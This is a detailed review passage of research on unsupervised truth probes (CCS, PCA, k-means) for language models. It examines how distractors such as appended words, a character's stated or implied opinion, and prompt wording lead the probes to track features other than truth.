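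The control is weaker than it seems. Roger passed made-up vectors through ten random layers. XORs were absent from the output when each feature appeared once in the input, but readable when the input contained many copies of each feature. Features in trained language models often have many copies, though perhaps not as many as this effect requires. If training creates the copies, shuffling the weights could destroy them. The XOR could then be missing from the shuffled model and still be a side effect of the architecture in the trained one.

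Some readers also distrusted the results because several of Marks's probes had accuracies far below 50%, when even a useless probe should score about 50% on independent data. He traced this to how he had split a small, carefully balanced dataset. If ten statements mention India and five are true, putting most of the true ones in the training set leaves mostly false ones for testing. A probe that learned "India means true" would then be wrong on most of the test statements about India.

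Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that the strange scores didn't come back with more data. Each input had random text from a LLaMA model, then either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He thought a deeper test would need features that aren't single words and that a linear probe can clearly read.

Another researcher tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon product reviews, using 100,000 reviews and an internal model. Probes for each feature alone were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. A probe that detects whether at least one of the features is present would get about the same accuracy, so the result may not be evidence of an XOR at all. The researcher had low confidence in it. In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, one commenter found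 accuracies above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

Marks's clearest cases combine features that come from single words, like "Banana" and "true", while the weak replication used the sentiment of a whole review. If XOR directions are common for conspicuous words and rare for subtler properties, an appended word would be an especially effective distractor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly predicted in the comments that models combine very prominent features with more things than less prominent ones. Nobody in the discussion tested this properly.

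Marks also offered a possible explanation for why CCS works on small models, which had puzzled him because he doubted that they understood the long prompts. If these models have directions for the XOR of simple word features, a probe could use rules such as "the review contains 'great' and the label word is 'positive', or neither is true". Such a probe would score well on film reviews without tracking truth. He did not test this explanation.

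### Useful computation or interference

Shah first suggested that a model might contain an XOR it has no use for because XORs are useful in general. A commenter extended this idea, suggesting that early layers compute many combinations before it is determined which ones later layers will need, and that most go unused. Marks thought this was possible but saw a difficulty. The model would need a general procedure that computes XORs of plain features but not XORs of XORs, so something in it would have to distinguish plain features from XORs.

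Interference would explain the same observations without assuming that the model computes the XOR for a purpose. A commenter named Hoagy proposed that a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, have a fixed amount of attention to distribute. If a head carries information about both features, the presence of one leaves less attention for the other. The model would then represent "banana" slightly differently after "positive" than after "negative". The product tb in the worked example represents only a systematic difference of this kind. The difference would usually be small, which fits the XOR's low ranking in Marks's PCA.

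Marks himself gave most weight to a third account, in which the XOR is a by-product of real computation. With features coded as 0 and 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

so a model that has a direction for "a and b" offers the XOR to any linear probe. Models have good reason to compute some ANDs. "First name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan" together identify a particular person. Nobody needs the AND of "Alice" and "not", but many other features might each correlate a little with it, and a probe could add up their signals. Marks admitted that he would find this surprising too, given how accurate his probes were.

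A toy network supports the by-product idea. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time. The standard version had 1,000 hidden neurons for 4,950 pairs, so the neurons had to contribute to many pairs at once. After training, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random.

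For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to whether each input has the high or the low weight. The classes respond differently to the four on-off combinations of the inputs, so a weighted sum of their responses can reproduce any yes-or-no function of the two inputs, including XOR, even though the network was trained only on AND. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the second layer still learned to read out the answers in a similar way. This is consistent with Roger's results on random layers and suggests that XORs don't need much learned structure.

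### How many XORs fit into a model

Marks also worried that if a model represented the XOR of any two of its features, and those XORs counted as features themselves, N features would produce about 2ᴺ combinations. It would then be impossible to list the model's truth-like features and check each one.

A theorem by Forster rules out the extreme case, in which a linear probe can read every combination of a model's features. A commenter used it to show that reading all 2ᴺ combinations of N features requires activations with at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so a probe could read all combinations of at most 24 features, far fewer than people believe such a model has.

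Activations can hold exponentially many features if only a few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store m features so that a linear probe can read each of them, provided that at most k are active at once. They also prove that no scheme can do much better. But k is too large for the full set of XORs, because whenever at least one of the N original features is on, half of the XORs are on, so k would be half of m.

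Shah had guessed that the effect fades as combinations get longer, so that models represent many XORs of two features but few of three or more. That still leaves many candidates, since a thousand features form 499,500 pairs.

Ordinary supervised probes seem to avoid most of these candidates, and Newgas offers a reason. In the toy network, a probe needs larger weights to read an XOR than to read a plain input. The largest weight on a class of neurons is about 13 for the XOR, compared with 4 for the plain input. Training methods usually penalize large weights, so a probe that could use either feature would normally end up using the plain one, though this depends on the type of penalty. The toy network is very different from a language model, but the result is consistent with Shah's answer to Marks.

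CCS can't benefit from this preference. Normalization removes the label word on its own, and the consistency term rules out the sentiment and the appended word on their own. The remaining features are combinations with the label word, and truth is only one of them.

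## A character's opinion in the prompt

A dataset in which half of the texts end in "Banana" is unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distractor, a character's opinion. They ran two further experiments on Chinchilla with prompts that introduce a person called Alice. In one, the prompt states what Alice thinks of each film review. In the other, the prompt describes how she answers questions about companies, and the model has to infer her answer to each new question.

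Farquhar and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to choose an opinion. Features for what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text, and a character's beliefs are consistent in much the same way as truth. Suppose CCS also required that "A and B" get a high score only if A and B both do. A probe for "Banana" would probably break this rule, but a probe for Alice's beliefs would mostly satisfy it, because someone who believes "A and B" normally believes both A and B. The researchers therefore expect that later methods with extra consistency checks could avoid distractors as trivial as a random word, but could still learn a simulated character's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge.

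### A stated opinion on each film review

The film-review experiment uses the same IMDb reviews, default prompt and training procedure as the "Banana" experiment. The modified prompt has four parts:

1. "Alice is an expert at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews", followed by a sentence claiming that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers.
2. The review.
3. "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative".
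4. "What do you think? I think it is", followed by the label word.

Farquhar and colleagues assigned the opinions at random, so Alice is right about only half of the reviews in spite of her reputation. With the four made-up reviews from the "Banana" example, the pairs could look like this:

| Review | Correct answer | Alice's opinion | Half that is true | Half that agrees with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
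| I laughed all the way through. | positive | positive | "positive" | "positive" |
| A warm and clever film. | positive | negative | "positive" | "negative" |
| Two hours I won't get back. | negative | positive | "negative" | "positive" |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | negative | "negative" | "negative" |

A probe that predicted Alice's opinion perfectly would get the first and last reviews right and the other two wrong, so its expected scores are the same as those of a probe that has learned "Banana".

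This design avoids one weakness of the "Banana" prompt. The opinion comes before the closing question, and the text still ends in the label word, so the probe takes its activation from the label word in both conditions. If the opinion appears in that activation, the model must have carried it forward from earlier in the text. However, the modified prompt also adds the introduction and replaces the closing sentence. Farquhar and colleagues ran a version with these changes and no stated opinion, but they report only how well the probes predicted Alice's view, so it is unclear whether the new wording alone made the sentiment harder to find.

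PCA, k-means and CCS all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Unlike with "Banana" and "Shed", the CCS runs did not split into two groups, so the starting weights mattered much less. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, but a model tuned to follow instructions needed several.

In the plot of the top three principal components, the points group mainly by Alice's opinion, with subgroups for positive and negative reviews. So the sentiment was still in the activations, but it was less prominent than the opinion. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a supervised probe using logistic regression still classified 85% of the held-out reviews correctly with Alice's opinion in the prompt.

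The XOR explanation of the "Banana" result also applies here. Both halves of a pair contain the same opinion, so a probe can predict the opinion only from a feature for whether it agrees with the label word. A model has no obvious use for the combination of "positive" and "Banana", but tracking whether "positive" agrees with an opinion stated two sentences earlier should help it predict text, especially when the prompt describes people who always copy Alice. This may be why the CCS runs were more uniform, though Farquhar and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

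### Alice's opinion or a repeated word

Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes detect what Alice believes or only whether the word in "Alice thinks it is positive" matches the label word. A probe that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch would have a CCS loss of zero, like the probe that combines the label word with "Banana" or "Shed". It would always predict Alice's opinion, without any information about Alice or what an opinion is. It would work equally well if the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence such as "The password is positive".

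The versions of the experiment on other datasets have the same problem. For yes-no questions about a passage, the prompt gives Alice's view as "true" or "false", and the label words are "True" and "False". For topic classification, her view is "choice 1" or "choice 2", and the label words are "1" and "2". In the yes-no version, the words are the same, but the tokens differ because the labels are capitalized.

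Farquhar and colleagues do not report two tests that could help separate the effect of Alice's opinion from that of the repeated word. One would say that Alice loved or hated the film, which keeps her opinion but removes the repeated word. The other would replace her opinion with an irrelevant sentence, like the one about the password, that keeps the repeated word. If the probes followed the password as readily as the opinion, that would be strong evidence for word matching.

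The probes might also measure how well the label word fits the text before it. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a speaker who then says "I think it is" will probably repeat her answer, and the other label word would be surprising. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes a similar limitation of its truth probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

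Alice is supposedly an expert, so her opinion is evidence about the review, and a probe that tracks truth as far as the prompt reveals it could take her opinion into account. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how truth probes respond when a related statement comes first, such as the claim that four children are playing in some water before the claim that the children are wet. The probes' outputs generally changed with the earlier statement, and often changed even when it should have made no difference. It would therefore not be surprising if "Alice thinks it is positive" raised the score of "positive". But a probe that weighed her opinion against the review would still get the clear-cut reviews right, so its ground-truth accuracy would stay well above chance, whereas the probes on Chinchilla failed to predict the sentiment.

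A model could plausibly have a separate direction for what a character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used short stories in which the main character may be wrong about something. Linear probes on the model's activations could predict both the character's belief and the view of an all-knowing observer. *When Role-playing* trained a probe for whether people of a past era would have believed a statement, and this probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. Both studies trained these probes with labels, so they are evidence that such directions exist, but not that CCS found one in Chinchilla.

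A word-matching probe is as useless for detecting truth as a probe for Alice's beliefs. The difference between the two matters for the prediction about future methods, because a stricter consistency check might rule out a word-matching probe, as it might rule out a probe for "Banana". The film-review experiment therefore shows that a relevant sentence in the prompt can lead the probes to detect something other than truth, but it is weak evidence that they detect a simulated character's beliefs.

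### Alice's answers about companies

In the company experiment, Alice's answer to the final question never appears in the prompt, so there is no word to match. The experiment uses DBpedia, a dataset of short texts in fourteen categories such as company, animal and film. Each question gives a text and two choices, the correct category and a random wrong one, in random order. Before the question come three worked examples that Alice has answered:

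| Text in the worked example | Choices | Alice's answer in the default prompt | Alice's answer in the modified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blue Room, by a rock band | Album, Building | Album | Album |
| Phase, an audio company | Company, Animal | Company | Animal |
| Thai Beverage, a drinks company | Album, Company | Company | Album |

In the modified prompt, a comment after the second example explains that Alice is an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid the answer "Company". The comment after the third adds that she always gives the wrong answer on this topic "because she doesn't like capitalism". The prompt then gives a new text with two choices, followed by "Alice says" and a choice number. The two halves of the contrast pair differ only in whether this number is 1 or 2.

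Farquhar and colleagues call this opinion implicit, but the prompt nearly states it. The last sentence before the new question is "In the next example she again won't say Company," so the model only has to recognize that a text is about a company and pick the other choice.

Alice avoids the word "Company" even when it "would be the usual answer", so she presumably knows that Thai Beverage is a company, and her answer isn't really her opinion. A probe that gets the companies wrong must be tracking what she would say rather than what she believes. The experiment is therefore relevant to the original hope for CCS, which was to read the truth from the activations even when the text is a lie, as in the Diplomacy example of Burns and colleagues.

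### Why half of the questions are about companies

If the fourteen categories were equally common, about 7% of the questions would be about companies. Alice would be right on the other 93%, and a probe that had learned her answers would look like a very good truth probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a subset in which half of the texts are about companies and half are from the other thirteen categories. Alice is then wrong on half of the questions, and her answers no longer correlate with the correct ones.

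Researchers usually decide which side of a probe means "true" by choosing the reading with the higher accuracy, but this causes a problem on the subset. A probe that gives Alice's answers is right on all the other topics and wrong on all the companies, so its accuracy is 50%. If its predictions are reversed, it is right on all the companies and wrong on everything else, which is also 50%. The choice between the two readings would then be random, and averaging over runs could hide the pattern entirely.

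So they choose the side using only the questions about other topics, where Alice and the answer key agree, and then keep that choice for the companies. This means that accuracy on companies can fall below 50%, unlike most accuracies in this literature. The expected scores are:

| What the probe has learned | Accuracy on other topics | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|
| The correct choice | 100% | 100% |
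| Alice's answer | 100% | 0% |
| Whether the text is about a company | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

A probe that detects companies gives the same number for every company. The order of the choices is random, so that number is correct half the time and the probe scores 50%.

### Results on companies

With the default prompt, the probes had high accuracy on companies and on other topics. With the anti-capitalist prompt, the CCS runs split into two groups by their accuracy on companies, and almost half of the 50 runs gave Alice's answer instead of the correct one. CCS still did relatively well on the other topics, so the failure was mostly limited to companies. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, even on companies.

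A simpler rule, such as "the chosen category is not Company", wouldn't produce these scores. It would give Alice's answer on every company, but its accuracy on the other topics would be about 54%, because "Company" is the wrong choice in only about one in thirteen of those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that PCA and k-means are still sensitive to the modified prompt, although their accuracy doesn't show it. Their evidence is a plot of the top three principal components, where the points form four distinct clusters according to whether choice 1 or choice 2 is correct and whether the text is about a company. The separation by company is more pronounced than with the default prompt.

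They describe a split between companies and other topics as a split by Alice's opinion, which isn't quite right. A classifier that divided the points this way would only detect companies, and would score 50% on both kinds of question. To give Alice's answers, it would have to group them like this:

| Topic of the text | Correct choice | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 2 |
| Company | 2 | 1 |
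| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

To match Alice's answers, a probe must group the companies whose correct choice is 2 with the other texts whose correct choice is 1. If the four clusters lie at the corners of a flat rectangle, these two are diagonally opposite, and no linear probe can separate the two diagonals within that plane. The CCS runs that gave Alice's answers therefore probably used another direction that does separate them. The plot shows that the description of Alice changed the activations, but it doesn't show that PCA was close to learning her answers.

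The worked example with directions P and Q suggests why CCS and PCA could disagree. PCA always picks the stronger of two directions, however small the difference, while the result of a CCS run depends on its starting weights. If the direction for Alice's answer were 85% as strong as the direction for the correct choice, PCA would find the correct choice every time, but about 45% of CCS runs would start closer to the direction for Alice's answer and end up there. If this explains the Chinchilla results, the two features were about equally prominent, and PCA was accurate only because the direction for the correct choice was slightly stronger. However, the example has only two directions, and nobody has measured the two strengths in Chinchilla.

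### What the model expects Alice to say

Unlike the default prompt used with the film reviews, the company prompt ends with a statement about Alice, not about the text. If a text is about a company and "Company" is choice 1, the expected ending is "Alice says 'Choice 2'". That ending is arguably also the true one, since the prompt has explained that she avoids the word. A probe that identified truth perfectly in this sense would score 0% on companies.

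This weakens the result as a refutation of CCS, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what the text is about. They would get a wrong answer either way and might not notice the ambiguity in their own prompt.

It would help to know whether Chinchilla itself answered as Alice would, but Farquhar and colleagues don't report its own answers. Laurito and colleagues do report them for three smaller models. The table shows the share of questions about companies that each model answered correctly:

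| Model | Alice answers correctly in the examples | Alice avoids "Company" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

The description of Alice clearly influenced the models' answers. But when Laurito and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B with the same prompt, most CCS runs were accurate on companies, none came close to 0%, and the PCA probe was 100% accurate. So the probes often found the correct answer when the model gave Alice's, as Burns and colleagues hoped unsupervised probes would. The probes therefore weren't simply detecting the answer the model was about to give.

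They could not reproduce the result from Chinchilla on any of the three models. They favor size as the explanation, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and a larger model may represent Alice's bias more clearly. If this is right, the problem should get worse as models grow. But Chinchilla and the smaller models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

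### A varying cue and a constant description

In the film-review prompt, the distractor is a word that changes from question to question, so anyone who compared a few prompts would notice it and could delete it. The company prompt contains no such word. Alice's description and the worked examples are the same in every modified prompt. Normalization subtracts whatever they add equally to all the activations, leaving their effect on how the model processes each new text.

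That effect can create a feature that varies even though the description doesn't. Truth depends on the label word and the correct choice. Agreement with Alice also depends on whether the text is about a company, so it is an XOR of three features, and Shah guessed that models represent few of those. But a model predicting the next word after "Alice says" has to compute her answer anyway. Her answer is then a single feature, and a probe needs only the XOR of that feature and the label word.

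The stated opinion had a strong effect with all three methods, but a repeated word could explain it. The company result can't come from matching a stated answer, because the choice numbers in the worked examples are the same in every prompt. However, it is less robust, since only CCS was affected and fewer than half of its runs gave Alice's answers.

In practice, a description that is the same in every prompt is harder to guard against than a stated opinion. Developers often begin every prompt with the same account of who is speaking or how to answer. A researcher would normally treat this text as part of the setup, but it can still affect what a probe learns. Stated opinions are easier to look for and can be removed, whereas every prompt needs some wording. Canavan and colleagues later tested a stated opinion on mathematics problems, with a professor in place of Alice.

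## Changing the wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment with no added distractor, changing only the wording around the questions. They wrote three versions of the prompt that a researcher might plausibly choose and trained new probes on each. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy depended heavily on the version.

### Three templates for the same questions

The questions come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin et al. kept 437 questions after discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, then used that experience to write the other 380. The best model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with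 94% for a human participant.

Each question has several true and false reference answers. Farquhar and colleagues put a randomly chosen one into the prompt and asked whether it was true. The two halves of a contrast pair differ only in whether they end in "true" or "false". If the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck, the correct ending is "false".

The three templates differ in what comes before the question:

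| Template | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing |
| Literal | An instruction on how to answer |
| Professor | The same instruction, introduced as one given to "Professor Smith", then "Here are the Professor's responses:" |

The instruction is to "interpret each question literally, and as a question about the real world", research each answer without believing common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Farquhar and colleagues copied the professor text from a prompt that Lin and colleagues wrote to make GPT-3 more truthful, because they wanted a prompt that people might ordinarily use, not one designed to produce a particular result. The literal template tests whether mentioning a professor matters.

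The templates in the paper's appendix differ slightly from those in the main text. The closing question is worded differently, and the professor template lacks its final sentence. These small differences matter because the experiment tests the effect of wording.

### Results on Chinchilla and the T5 models

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default template and better with both the literal and professor templates. PCA and k-means improved the most. The literal template helped without introducing a character, so the gain doesn't depend on one. The paper shows the accuracies only as plots.

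The plots of the top three principal components fit these results. With the default template, the points don't cluster by whether the proposed answer is true, but with the other two templates such clusters are somewhat clearer.

The effect was weaker on the other two models. On T5-11B, most accuracies were at chance with every template, and the plots showed no grouping by truth. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions, the differences between templates were less systematic, although k-means did clearly better with the professor template than with the others. The appendix describes these results as similar to those for Chinchilla, which seems to overstate the similarity. The evidence that the template has a strong effect comes mainly from Chinchilla.

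The experiment also can't show what the probes learned from the default prompts. Since nobody inserted a distractor, there is no second set of labels to compare the probes' answers with, as there was for "Banana" and "Shed". The probes may have learned some unknown feature of the questions, or truth may have been too faintly represented for them to learn anything useful.

### Why choosing a template takes labels

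Farquhar and colleagues argue from this result that CCS is not a principled method. Training a probe on contrast pairs requires choosing a template, and on Chinchilla this choice made a large difference. The logic of true and false statements, which motivates the CCS loss, doesn't determine which template to use. The plainest wording gave the worst accuracy, so it isn't a safe default. Comparing accuracies can identify the best template, but that requires labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

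Choosing the template with the lowest CCS loss, the way Burns and colleagues choose among training runs, could select one that makes an irrelevant feature prominent, because a probe for any yes-or-no property can reach a loss of zero. Choosing the template whose activations form the clearest groups has the same problem, since the "Banana" prompts also produced clear groups.

A better reply is that choosing among three templates takes very few labels. Fifty labelled questions would usually be enough to tell a template with 60% accuracy from one with 80%. Researchers already use labels to decide which side of a probe means "true", so this would be a small addition. But people would have to be able to answer the labelled questions, and the best template for those may not be the best for questions beyond human ability. The argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for CCS as a way to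 save labels on ordinary questions. It is a more serious problem for the original purpose, finding out what a model holds true when people can't check.

### Whether the instruction is irrelevant

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected truth, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt tells the model to interpret things literally. This is doubtful for TruthfulQA, because the instruction closely matches the standard behind the answer key. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false, although it is true within astrology. Without the instruction, a model could reasonably read some questions as being about a story or a superstition. A probe that tracked truth perfectly under that reading would be less accurate on this answer key.

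It isn't clear how many questions this affects. Lin and colleagues estimate that people who read their instructions would disagree with 2–6% of their evaluations, too few to explain a large drop in accuracy. But those people know the standard, which the default template doesn't state. Laurito and colleagues inspected the questions by hand and found so many ambiguous ones that they used a different dataset for the main version of their experiment.

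The instruction may also change whose judgement the model predicts. Chinchilla was trained to continue text, and a text that opens with a warning against myths is more likely to continue with careful verdicts. If so, the probes could be tracking the verdict expected of a careful writer. Farquhar and colleagues would probably not regard this as a defence of CCS, since they doubt such methods can separate a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's.

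The instruction fits the task badly in some respects. Most of it is advice for writing an answer, but the prompt asks for a verdict on an existing answer. The professor template also leaves unclear whether the Professor gave the proposed answer or the verdict. If the Professor gave the answer, then someone described as a careful expert is wrong about half of the time.

We can learn little from the original GPT-3 results about why the instruction helps. The instruction raised the share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from answers that avoided the question. The probes on Chinchilla can't improve in this way, because every text ends in "true" or "false".

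The results are also hard to interpret because researchers usually reverse a probe's predictions when its accuracy is below 50%. A probe that followed popular misconceptions on every question would therefore have its accuracy reported as 100% instead of 0%. So poor accuracy with the default template can't mean that the probes consistently followed popular belief, and good accuracy with the other templates doesn't entirely rule out that possibility.

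### The same templates on CommonClaim

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B, but the accuracy of the probes varied so much between runs that they drew no conclusion. Their main version uses CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that they describe as containing many misconceptions and traps. They adapted the instruction slightly, so that it refers to claims instead of questions. The table shows the accuracy of the probes on held-out data, and of the model's own answers:

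| Method (Mistral-7B) | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, average of 50 runs | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

As on Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes did better with the instruction, and PCA gained more than CCS. The supervised probe did equally well with all three templates, so with labels, information about truth was as easy to read from the default template's activations as from the others.

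The instruction didn't make the model's own answers more accurate, and with the professor template they got worse. So better answers from the model don't explain why the probes improved in Mistral-7B.

Laurito and colleagues conclude that no distractor is involved here and that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature. The supervised probe's constant 81% accuracy fits this explanation poorly, since a change in quality should affect that probe too. A change in relative prominence seems more likely. In their plots of the principal components, the three templates look almost the same, but with the literal and professor templates the split between true and false is slightly better aligned with the first component. PCA uses only that component, so a slight shift could raise its accuracy by 13 points. This is not proof, because Laurito and colleagues trained a separate supervised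 probe for each template, and equally accurate probes may use different directions.

### One template or several

Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 templates per dataset, nine on average, and trained each CCS probe on all of them together. They normalized the activations separately for each template. Without this step, the template could act as a distractor. Subtracting a separate average for each pairing of template and label word removes any feature that marks that pairing, and the same method would remove a feature for "Banana".

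This also helps explain why Burns and colleagues found CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than calibrated zero-shot prompting. Their result and Farquhar and colleagues' result can both be correct because the two groups measured different things. Burns and colleagues measured how the accuracy of a probe trained on all the prompts varied from one prompt to another. Farquhar and colleagues trained new probes for each template, so they measured how the choice of template affects what a probe learns.

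Farquhar and colleagues compared training on one template with training on several, using their three models and the standard prompts for three datasets:

| Dataset | Effect of using a single template |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | Slightly worse on Chinchilla and T5-11B, no different on T5-FLAN-XXL |
| IMDb | Slightly better on Chinchilla, with less variation between runs |
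| DBpedia | Slightly better on T5-11B |

The remaining results were roughly the same, and the researchers settled on one template for simplicity. This suggests that using several templates doesn't generally make the probes more accurate. The comparison doesn't test whether using several templates would protect against a bad one, because it leaves out TruthfulQA, where the choice of template mattered most.

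A made-up example shows how pooling templates could affect PCA. Suppose the differences within contrast pairs vary along two perpendicular directions, one for truth and one for another feature. An instruction in the prompt raises the variance along the truth direction from 4 to 16, while the variance along the other direction stays at 9. If the researcher normalizes each template separately and uses each for the same number of questions, the pooled variance along a direction is the average of the templates' variances along it.

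| Templates used | Variance for truth | Variance for the other feature | Feature PCA finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 9 | The other feature |
| With instruction | 16 | 9 | Truth |
| One of each | 10 | 9 | Truth |
| Two plain, one with instruction | 8 | 9 | The other feature |

In a pool of templates, one good template can make up for a bad one, but the result depends on how many of each the researcher includes. The researcher must therefore choose a mixture instead of a single template, and the loss is no better a guide to that choice. Pooling also cannot remove a feature that is prominent in every template, such as a character's opinion.

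## Differences between models, datasets, layers and random starts

Most of the results so far come from Chinchilla, with one dataset per experiment. Farquhar and colleagues repeat the distractor experiments on other datasets and on the two T5 models in their appendices. The same distractor can mislead the probes on one dataset and leave them accurate on another, and on some datasets the outcome depends on the random start.

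### The random words on other datasets and models

The table shows what happened when "Banana" or "Shed" ended each text:

| Model | IMDb | BoolQ | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Probes miss the sentiment, and many learn the word | Roughly the same, but accuracy isn't high even without the words | PCA and k-means stay accurate, and CCS runs split |
| T5-11B | Same pattern as Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | Same pattern as Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | All unsupervised probes are at chance |

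For Chinchilla on DBpedia, the activations separate mainly by which choice is correct, along the top principal component, and less by the appended word, along the second. Because the correct choice is the stronger feature here, the reverse of the worked example, PCA finds the right answer, while some CCS runs find it and others find the appended word.

An unsupervised probe can learn a feature other than truth even when the task is easy. Burns and colleagues speculate that right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in the activations on easy tasks, such as judging product reviews. Film reviews are about as easy to judge, but on those an appended word was the stronger feature.

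On DBpedia with T5-11B, the unsupervised probes learned neither the topic nor the word. Logistic regression still solved the task, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was present but not prominent enough for the other methods to find. However, they scored logistic regression on its training questions, as in their other experiments.

T5-FLAN-XXL resisted the random words better than the other two models, although some of its CCS runs still learned them. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning changes the activations in a way that helps unsupervised methods recover the right answer. The results of Burns and colleagues on T0, another model tuned on many tasks, don't fit this well. Their average accuracies over ten datasets were:

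| Method | T5 | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 84.6% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 71.5% | 77.6% |
| PCA | 68.3% | 65.3% |

T0's training covered nine of the ten datasets. The supervised probe and CCS both did better on T0 than on T5, but PCA did slightly worse. So tuning on a task can make the right answer easier to read from the activations without making it the most prominent feature. The comparison isn't clean, because the activations came from T5's encoder (the part that reads the input) but from T0's decoder (the part that writes the output).

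### Repeating the character's opinion

In the stated-opinion experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many times the prompt mentions Alice's view, from zero to seven. The first mention is "Alice thinks it is positive", and later ones include "She is sure you also think it is positive" and "She says definitely positive". One mention was enough for the probes to learn Alice's view on T5-11B and Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, and its main results use five. Even then, its CCS runs were more divided than those on the other models.

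Repetition doesn't show whether the probes detect Alice's opinion or a matching word, because each new sentence makes her sound more certain and also repeats the word.

Alice's opinion was a stronger distractor than the random words "Banana" and "Shed". The unsupervised methods most often learned her opinion on all three datasets and all three models, including on DBpedia, where PCA and k-means had stayed accurate on Chinchilla with the random words. The methods were therefore more likely to learn the distractor when the prompt repeated it or when it matched a label word. They were less likely to do so when the right answer was already the most prominent feature, and in the one instruction-tuned model.

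### The anti-capitalist prompt on the T5 models

On T5-11B, describing Alice as an anti-capitalist made little difference. With both the default and the modified prompt, CCS scored much better on companies than on other topics, where it scored about 60%.

The probe's scores make sense if it could tell whether the answer "Company" fits a text but couldn't judge the other thirteen categories. It would then get every company question right and about 54% of the others. Farquhar and colleagues conclude instead that the probe had mostly learned whether a text is about a company. That can't be literally right, because such a probe would score only 50% on company questions too.

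The dataset probably encouraged this. Half of its texts are about companies, so whatever separates right from wrong "Company" answers varies across half the questions, while each other category appears in only a few. Farquhar and colleagues chose this balance to expose Alice's bias, but it may have made one topic unusually prominent.

T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on companies and on other topics with both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a more emphatic description of Alice would change this, but they didn't test it.

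### Layers and token positions

In the stated-opinion experiment on Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS probes predicted Alice's view instead of the sentiment at every layer they tested. Moving the probe to another layer would therefore not have solved the problem, at least for this distractor. Without the opinion, PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better across the layers.

Layers matter in other settings. Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. When they put absurd answers before each question, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on UnifiedQA's decoder but changed little on the encoder. Alice's opinion is a harder case because a model needs it to predict the next word, and it was already prominent in the middle of Chinchilla.

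The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Schouten and Bloem trained probes at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b on two neighbouring tokens, the answer and the full stop after it. They added no distractor. The table gives the accuracy of PCA at both tokens and the median accuracy of 30 CCS runs at the full stop:

| Dataset | PCA, answer | PCA, full stop | CCS, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
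| Statements comparing numbers | 100% | 56% | 92% |
| Statements about cities | 99% | 51% | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 93% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Spanish-English translations | 98% | 99% | 99% |

On three of the five datasets, moving the probe by one token reduced PCA's accuracy almost to chance. The activations still encoded truth, but on a lower principal component. For the city statements, the second component classified 97% correctly.

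The "Banana" experiment also moved the probe to a later token, without a control for the move. Schouten and Bloem found no loss of accuracy at the later token on IMDb, the dataset used in the main experiment. The move alone is therefore less likely to explain the failure on Chinchilla, though its effect could differ between models.

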